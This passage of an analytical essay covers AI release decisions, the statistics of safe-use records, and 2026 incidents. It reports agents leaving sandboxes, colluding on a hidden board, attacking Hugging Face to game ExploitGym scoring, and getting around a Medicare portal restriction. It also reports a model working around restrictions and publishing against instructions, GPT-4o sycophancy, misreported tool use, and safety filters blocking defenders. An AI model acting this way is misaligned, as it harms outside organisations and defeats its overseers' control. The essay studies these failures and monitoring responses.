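In 2025, OpenAI described its treatment of GPT-2 in 2019 as "outsized caution" and traced it to its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

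He also objected to judging the decision by its outcome. He wrote that releasing GPT-2 all at once would probably have been fine, but that nobody knew that in February 2019. This is surely right, just as wearing a seat belt isn't too cautious because a journey ends without a crash.

The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's announcement gave ordinary misuse as the reason for withholding the model and did not mention a leap to AGI. But OpenAI's later account also has some support. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that people who built AGI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating its own in case none existed. So OpenAI was partly rehearsing for AGI, but it could do that without expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

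Brundage was more worried about future models. He feared that OpenAI was starting to treat concerns as alarmist and would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, when it tightened its controls because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. This is some evidence, though only from one case, that the company had not adopted the attitude he feared.

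Clark later drew a more sceptical lesson from GPT-2. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, he said it is hard to know when imagined risks will materialise, on what scale, and how severe they will be. He thought this made them a poor basis for current policy. This uncertainty is also a good reason to look at how people actually misuse a model.

### Misuse that OpenAI did not expect

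In June 2020 OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 through an API, which lets outside developers use a model while it stays on the company's servers. Unlike with GPT-2, the company could see how people used the model and cut off anyone who abused it. It began with a private trial, reviewed what customers planned to build, and limited how much they could use the model.

OpenAI had paid particular attention to influence operations, in which governments or other groups try to mislead the public. People had written long articles by hand for earlier campaigns, so OpenAI capped the length of text GPT-3 could produce.

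In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022), OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse its models for a much wider range of aims, including promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. A pilot study found that the cap on length had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which can make misleading material look popular, might be the greater danger.

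Here real use taught OpenAI something that several years of research and workshops had not. Academic tests had helped little either, because they often did not reflect the misuse that the company was seeing. But the abuse OpenAI found was probably not a fair sample of all abuse, because people who run influence operations try hard to stay hidden, whereas spammers are fairly easy to catch. The company's findings therefore do not show that influence operations were rare.

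### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery, and that the user ratings probably made things worse because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

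Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of users who tried the new version with those of users on the old one, and users seemed to like the new version. The only warning came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly identified the problem as sycophancy.

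OpenAI trusted the favourable results of its automated tests and A/B test over its expert testers' vague unease. It later called this "the wrong call", and Willison (2025) thought it was the biggest mistake.

OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly, in about five days. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a few days could affect a great many of them. OpenAI's two accounts do not estimate how many users the flattery harmed.

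Better testing could almost certainly have found this fault. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company had instructed its models to avoid it in published guidelines, but it didn't measure sycophancy in any of the tests it used to decide whether to launch. A simple test would have been to ask the model the same question twice, adding a mistaken opinion from the user the second time, and see whether the answer changed.

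A larger A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattering answers. The small trial was a sensible step, but OpenAI used the wrong measure, since it had already trained the model partly on users' approval.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if it could not measure them precisely. It planned to let willing users try some versions early. It had also learned how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which would have been hard to discover through laboratory tests.

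### The model that kept trying

OpenAI found the next fault before releasing the model to the public. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited use of the model inside the company and monitored what it did.

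Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Each action could seem acceptable even though the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Once, the model published work outside the company against its instructions. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but others had already seen and used it.

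OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that the model became worse at remembering its instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that checks the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has reviewed it. Users could also now see more of what the model was doing.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

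Every part of the loop worked here, and few people were exposed in the process. The evidence that the repair succeeded is weaker. OpenAI didn't report how many bad actions the monitor caught, and it tested the new safeguards on the kind of incident that had prompted them. It also acknowledged that the model might behave differently in a replay. A few quiet weeks with a small group of users provide little evidence about rare failures, and in the same month some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

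In one sense, a test did find the behaviour first, because the model published its work during an internal evaluation of its abilities rather than while helping staff with everyday tasks. But OpenAI's existing safety tests had missed the problem, probably because they suited models that worked for shorter periods. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restriction, so a ten-minute test would not have revealed the problem.

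OpenAI knew it was building a model for long tasks and could have prepared longer safety tests before giving staff access. These tests would probably have revealed the model's general tendency to persist, but might not have revealed every way it would find around a restriction, so the monitored trial would still have been useful.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has also tried to get some of the benefits of release without releasing anything, through a method called deployment simulation. It introduced the method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gave the full results for OpenAI the following month.

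The researchers start with recent conversations between an existing model and ChatGPT users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying details. They delete the model's last reply and ask the unreleased model to write a new one. Another AI model checks the new replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. The share of replies that show misbehaviour becomes the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers measure the same behaviours in real conversations to check how accurate the forecast was.

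Researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their median forecast of how often a behaviour would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean predicting about 7 or 15.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse conversations that had made earlier models misbehave, were right in only 7 of them.

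Replaying real conversations also makes tests harder for a model to identify. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled almost every traditional test as a test, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations, about the same as the 5.4% of real ones it labelled that way.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were less impressive overall, and on average no better than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Such forecasts are still useful, since a company most needs a warning when something changes.

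The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to remove. They found that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before it first appeared, in GPT-5.1. But this was one fairly common fault, and they checked with hindsight.

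These results are also relevant to OpenAI's premise that progress is continuous. GPT-5.4 and its predecessor were closely related, yet more than half of the 20 behaviours changed in frequency by a factor of 1.5 or more. The earlier model was a useful guide to the next one, but only a rough one, even though the step between them was small. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work if models' capabilities changed suddenly.

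The method can also help before internal deployment. The researchers took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, and replayed them with the then unreleased GPT-5.5. Running an untested agent on live systems could cause the harm they were trying to predict, so another AI model simulated the systems' responses. When a third model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

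Outsiders can use a weaker version of this method. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's private data.

Deployment simulation would probably have exposed the flattering version of GPT-4o, if someone had thought to check the replies for flattery. It would have shown how the update answered real messages, without measuring whether users enjoyed the answers. It might well have missed the long-running model's behaviour, because the old sessions came from models that tended to give up sooner and would have included few tasks that ran long enough.

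It is also poorly suited to rare faults. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service handling 100 million messages a day, a fault at that rate would appear 500 times daily. If each case were merely annoying, the company could find and fix the fault after release, but if a single case could cause a disaster, it would need tests designed to provoke the fault.

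## How much does a record of safe use prove?

Developers often defend a system by citing how many times people have used it without serious harm. How much this proves depends mostly on how rare the harm is. A developer can learn a lot about a common fault from a few thousand uses, but may learn almost nothing about a rare catastrophe even from a hundred million.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing each time someone uses it, and that one use does not affect another. The chance that it gets through n uses without failing is

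(1 − p)ⁿ.

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. So we can ask how high p could be before a clean run of n uses would be a surprise, meaning something that happens less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

According to the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent uses without a failure. After 300 such uses, for example, the bound is about 1%.

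The bound means that a clean run this long would have been unlikely if the true rate were above 3/n. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that would also depend on what we knew before the first use. The true rate could still be far below 3/n.

The Space Shuttle flew 24 missions without losing a shuttle before the Challenger disaster. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 8. NASA's managers believed the rate was 1 in 100,000, and they would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support that figure from the flight record alone.

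### How far must a self-driving car drive?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe as that, a developer would need

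3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

This is the minimum distance a developer would have to test, since even a very good car will probably be in a fatal crash eventually. One death during the test would raise it to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, or to show that they were 20% safer than human drivers.

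| Miles needed, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure a rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To have an 80% chance of showing that a car 20% safer than human drivers really is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

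Car crashes injure about 70 times as many people as they kill, so a developer needs about a seventieth as much driving to measure its cars' injury rate as to measure their death rate. Rarer events take more driving to measure, so a developer whose cars kill fewer people needs longer to measure their death rate.

A larger fleet would cover the 275 million miles sooner. Kalra (2016) calculated in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks. But putting 10,000 cars on the road is already a large release, so the developer would have to expose the public to the cars to find out whether doing so was safe.

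### A one-in-a-billion catastrophe

Now suppose that one use of an AI system in a billion ends in catastrophe. The chance that 100 million uses will pass without one is

(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^100,000,000 ≈ 90%.

A perfectly safe system would have a 100% chance of a clean record. The dangerous system is almost as likely to have one, so a clean record barely helps us tell them apart. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities were equally likely should still put the chance of danger at about 47.5% after 100 million clean uses.

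If each use of a service has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, and the service handles 100 million uses a day, it will cause a catastrophe every ten days on average. By the rule of three, its developer would need 3 billion uses without a catastrophe, or a month of service, to rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence. A developer can't collect such evidence without running the risk, and if the risk really were one in a billion, there would be a 95% chance of a catastrophe within that month.

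So for the worst harms, a developer has to rely mainly on other evidence, such as theory and tests designed to provoke a failure. A safety argument can be flawed, as the collider cases showed, but people can check it before anyone gets hurt.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule of three assumes that the system and its conditions of use stay the same, that uses are independent, and that somebody notices every failure. AI developers can rarely rely on all of these.

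A new model breaks the first assumption. Nobody has used it yet, so strictly speaking the count of clean uses goes back to zero. Its predecessor's record is still some evidence, since the two may share much of their training and many of their safeguards, but there is no formula for how much weight to give it.

A record of safe use proves less when the users change. Suppose office workers have held a million harmless conversations with a chatbot, and the company then offers it to teenagers. The teenagers may ask about different things and believe answers that an adult would question. The company still has good evidence about office workers but very little about teenagers.

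An adversary changes the conditions much more sharply. Suppose one phrasing in a billion gets a model to explain how to make a weapon. Ordinary users will hardly ever type it, but an attacker who searches systematically might find it in an afternoon and could then use it every time. Without any change to the model, the failure rate for that attacker would rise from one in a billion to nearly 100%.

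Adversaries also break the assumption of independence, because they can share a trick that works. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so one discovery can lead to hundreds of failures. Repetition breaks the assumption too, but less noticeably. If 1,000 people each ask a model almost the same question 1,000 times, the company's million uses may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent uses would. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million.

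Finally, a failure that nobody notices looks just like a success. If people notice only a fraction v of failures, the upper bound rises to

3 ÷ (v × n).

A company that hears about only one failure in ten needs ten times as many uses to support the same claim as one that hears about every failure. Adversaries hide what they do, new users may not know what to report, and a new model may fail in ways that the old monitors were not designed to detect. Some harms also take years to appear. A guest article in Business and Finance gives the example of leaded petrol, which made cars much more reliable but caused lead poisoning. A driver could have filled up with it a thousand times and recorded every use as a success.

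### What Waymo can and cannot measure

Self-driving taxis come much closer to meeting these assumptions than chatbots do. The operator knows how far each car has driven, crashes are hard to miss, and US regulators require companies to report them. Waymo, which runs one such service, regularly publishes comparisons between its cars and human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

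Over that distance, Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected of human drivers. With so many crashes, the difference can hardly be luck. The cars were in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers. This reduction is less certain, because chance could easily have changed such a small count. But even if the cars' true average over that distance were nine, the reduction would still be about 85%.

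Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not yet driven far enough in its operating areas for a statistically significant result. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely be enough to show that Waymo's cars were safer. Waymo therefore simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but the simulation covered only crashes that humans had, and the software might cause fatal crashes of a kind that humans rarely do.

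Waymo has an interest in good results, but other researchers can check them. The company uses the crash reports it files with regulators, offers its data for download, and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. It also adjusts for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that human drivers do not report to the police.

The published comparison covers city streets but not motorways, and none of the cities has much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that Waymo's cars drive only on roads that have been mapped in advance. The results are therefore strong evidence about safety on the streets where Waymo already operates, but weaker evidence about safety on snowy mountain roads.

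The comparison also combines many versions of Waymo's software. The company says this is normal practice in road-safety research, and that splitting the data would leave too few miles in each group. Both points are fair, but the combined record may not show how safe a new version is, and that version's own record may be too short to show it. Suppose a new version has driven 2.7 million miles, 1% of the total. Human drivers would have had about 0.6 serious crashes over that distance, so a version no better than a human would still have no serious crashes more than half the time.

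Waymo uses a safety case, not its crash data, to decide whether a new version is safe enough. It later uses the crash data to check whether its process for approving new versions works. This seems the right way to use a track record. Each good result gives some reason to trust the next safety case, though less if the next version is very different.

### The case for trial and error

A developer that can't prove a system is safe before people use it has to decide whether to release it anyway. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for going ahead in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He attacked the rule that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. Nobody can give that guarantee, so anyone who followed the rule could never try anything new.

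Wildavsky also argued that refusing to try things is itself dangerous. The same medicine can cure one patient and harm another, and a society that bans it to prevent the harm also loses the cures. Small mistakes also teach people how to avoid large ones. Since nobody can foresee most dangers, he thought it was usually better to build up the wealth, knowledge and flexibility to recover from whatever happens than to spend heavily on preventing particular disasters that may never come. But he accepted that prevention makes sense when a danger is likely and well understood.

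Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and those deaths would continue while developers waited for a perfect self-driving car. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

The argument is much weaker when the first mistake could be enormous. The philosopher Robert Goodin, whom Wildavsky quotes and disputes, argued that nuclear power was a bad subject for trial and error. People can learn safely from mistakes only if they are small, quick to show up and correctable. Wildavsky could reply that banning nuclear power also does harm, such as more deaths from burning coal. That is a good reason to consider the harm caution can do, but it does not reduce the damage a large mistake would cause.

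### Should society wait or try?

Economists have modeled this disagreement mathematically. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

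In the paper's main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot then stop using it. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the chance that the technology is dangerous, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain this year is greater than the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss is

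(chance that the disaster arrives this year) × (chance of being stuck) × (total cost of being stuck).

In one example sector, a disaster would do damage worth twice the new technology's output. After 20 years, at the slower of two assumed growth rates, the new technology would produce about 13% more than the old one. But the expected loss from a disaster would be about 27% of the old technology's annual output, so the sector should wait. After 30 years, the gain would be about 20% and the expected loss about 18%, so the sector should switch. Sectors with more to lose should wait longer, and the whole economy would take about 40 years to adopt the technology.

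If the new technology improves faster, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, because in the model a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies will adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage, which is the problem Shavell described. As one remedy, they consider letting companies use the technology freely where it could do little harm, but keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

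In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects that people often discover harms only by using a technology. In his two-period model, wider use of AI in the first period makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second.

We can see how this changes the answer with some invented numbers. Suppose that full use of AI brings $1 billion in benefits in each period. There is a 35% chance that it also does $3 billion of damage in each period. On average, using it loses

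35% × $3 billion − $1 billion = $50 million

per period, so if nobody could learn anything, nobody should use it. But suppose that a period of full use always reveals whether AI is harmful, and that people can then stop. They lose $50 million on average in the first period. In the second, there is a 65% chance that they have found AI to be harmless and can go on to gain $1 billion, which is worth $650 million on average. Trying it is worth $600 million overall.

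If people cannot stop once they have started, full use loses $50 million in each period, so trying it is a mistake. But a smaller trial can still make sense. Suppose they begin with half use, which has a 50% chance of revealing any harm, and expand to full use only if they find none. The trial loses $25 million on average in the first period. In the second, the risk of being stuck with half use of a harmful technology costs $175 million, but the option to expand is worth $300 million, so the plan gains $100 million on average over the two periods.

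The two models differ mainly in where the evidence comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning". In his own model, people learn by using the technology. In the rule of three, n would be the number of years in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and the number of uses in Gans's. Waiting therefore provides evidence at little risk in the first model, but provides no evidence in the second.

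Whether people can reverse their decision also matters, but it does not explain the disagreement by itself. Gans finds that even when they cannot reverse it, learning by use can justify a trial that would otherwise seem not worth the risk. The chance to learn also makes people who already expect AI to be worthwhile more cautious, because they can start with less and expand later.

The better assumption depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. These depend on how millions of people change their behaviour, which no laboratory can reproduce. By contrast, researchers can run controlled trials to study how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it would be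 foolish to wait for an attack to find out.

Gans's argument is weakest for rare catastrophes. He assumes that full use for one period will certainly reveal any harm, but if one use in a billion ends in catastrophe, 100 million uses have only about a 10% chance of revealing the danger, and they reveal it only by causing a catastrophe. Gans mostly considers harms with recent precedents, such as lost jobs and cyberattacks, and treats catastrophic risk as a separate concern. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might help people learn, and that this could justify trying a technology in a few sectors first. Both models therefore leave room for small trials, but they differ over how soon to begin and how quickly to expand.

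### Conditions for a responsible experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of it to judge its risks and benefits. He treats its introduction into society as an experiment on the people it affects, and lists 16 conditions for doing this responsibly. A developer can't settle several of these alone, such as approval by democratically legitimate bodies and a fair distribution of harms and benefits. But it can judge for itself whether another condition is met, that there is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits.

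Five of the other conditions translate easily into decisions about a release.

Containment limits how much damage one failure can do. A developer can keep a model on its own servers, deny it access to important systems, or offer it only to users it has vetted. Containment matters most for rare and severe harms, because it can limit the damage even if the developer has no idea how likely a failure is.

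Small steps keep the number of failures low while the developer learns. By the rule of three, the failure rate after n clean uses could still be as high as 3/n. If the next step has ten times as many uses as all the earlier ones together, it could bring 30 failures on average. That may be acceptable if each failure is a silly answer, but not if each one kills somebody. If a single failure would be a disaster, a clean record cannot justify even one more step of the same size.

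Reversibility means both that the developer can withdraw the system and that people can recover from the harm. A company can switch off a chatbot in minutes, but it cannot take back weapon instructions that the chatbot has already given someone. A system also becomes harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it, so a developer should check at each step that it could still withdraw the system.

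Use counts as evidence only if developers monitor it. They should look for near misses as well as disasters, because near misses are more common and so provide more data. Waymo can learn more from injuries than from deaths for the same reason. But developers also have to take near misses seriously, unlike NASA, which had many scorched O-rings to study and treated them as evidence of a safety margin.

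**A stopping rule** sets out, before a trial begins, which results would end it. Suppose a company will tolerate a minor fault in one use out of 10,000 and plans a trial of 30,000 uses. At that rate, it would expect about three faults and would see seven or more only about 3% of the time, so it could agree to stop at the seventh. For a fault that could kill many people, it should stop at the first near miss.

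## How well did companies correct course after the AI agent incidents of 2026?

A stopping rule works only if somebody notices the fault, sees how serious it is and stops in time. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had to do this with agents, AI models that carry out tasks by running software and using other tools. During tests, their agents broke into other organisations' computers, which neither company had intended. A cautious public release would not have prevented the harm, because it came from the tests.

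| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests |
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent gets into Australia's Medicare statistics portal |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three breaches |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the Medicare breach |
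| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government about Medicare |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI model reaches the internet, and a wider pause begins |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure its models' full abilities, OpenAI switched off some of the usual safeguards and relied on isolated environments to contain the models.

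METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were looking for clues about how ExploitGym scored its tasks, so that they could cheat. Some joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

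OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, so the attack did not raise their scores. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer.

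Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached its data. On 19 July an alert about strange activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to investigate. They found the link to the intrusion a day later, when login credentials the agents had collected matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. By then nine days had passed since the attack began, and the agents had also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

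The damage was limited. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes agents running code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloading four private code repositories and reaching some internal data. They also misused accounts or applications belonging to customers of two other companies. Hugging Face reported no evidence in its first disclosure, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets its users download.

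### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the later incidents did not understand what this meant. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test.

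The agents kept going until 4 July, when they overloaded an internal service and crashed it. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, repaired the flaws they knew about and reported one of them to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

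The repairs on 5 and 6 July were competent security work, but they addressed particular software flaws when the bigger problem was a large group of agents looking for flaws. Fixing one flaw did little to stop agents that could find another within a day. NASA made a similar mistake when it kept flying the shuttle without understanding why its O-rings were eroding.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several of these signs, and OpenAI accepts that some should have led to an earlier response. The signs look clearer in hindsight than they were, because security teams deal with many alerts that come to nothing. But by 5 July OpenAI had evidence of a serious break-in by its own agents. A rule that ended testing after any unauthorised internet access would have stopped the work in May, though this would have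 caused some delay.

### What OpenAI could stop, and what nobody could undo

Switching off a model can be hard even on a company's own servers. A research company may have many versions running at once, and it needs a good record of where they are to switch them all off. OpenAI stopped the running ExploitGym tests soon after the alert of 19 July and blocked the evaluation entirely on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed.

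Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, but it could not undo the agents' access to private data. In one case an agent had copied some private test data into a public dataset. During the clean-up, Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Its staff had to use an openly available model on their own computers instead.

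OpenAI then began requiring automated monitors to read its agents' written reasoning during all reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) and evaluation that involves tools. The rule applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the work it covers.

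The 30-minute rule may matter more than the monitors. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI got an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and let the test continue. Under the 30-minute rule, responders would have needed a reason to continue the test rather than a reason to stop it. OpenAI shifted the burden of proof in the same way when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

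OpenAI's calculation about the monitors is also somewhat biased in their favour, since the company made it after studying the incident in detail. It is weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

OpenAI's customers were probably in much less danger than these tests might suggest. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The model that did most of the damage was also not meant for release. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the METR and Redwood investigation, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. But none of this protected Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the tests.

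### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, denied it some information. The agent got around the restriction, accessed files that were not public and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026).

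The harm again seems to have been small. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed internal file names and aggregate statistics, and that the portal does not hold individuals' private or financial data. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened patient records. Three other Australian agencies may also have been affected, though investigators had not confirmed this when the government made the breach public.

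Nobody noticed the breach for 54 days, until OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while searching its records for misbehaviour by its models. OpenAI told the Australian government 30 days later, by emailing a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws. The agency that runs the portal passed the news to Australia's cyber-security agency on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach about a week later and complained to Sam Altman about the delay. Australia set up a taskforce, which will also consider whether anyone committed a crime.

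OpenAI and the Australian government share the blame for the first 54 days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation will examine why the government's own systems missed the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on emails and text messages, reports delays in Canberra as well. But OpenAI was responsible for the 30 days after the discovery.

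OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". It could have sent a provisional warning within a day or two and corrected it later, though it is reasonable to check a serious claim before making it. OpenAI had warned Hugging Face on the same day it found the link, when Hugging Face already knew about its attacker and had begun repairs. Australia needed a quick warning more, because it did not know anything was wrong and could not look for damage or close the hole until it received one.

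### Anthropic's three breaches

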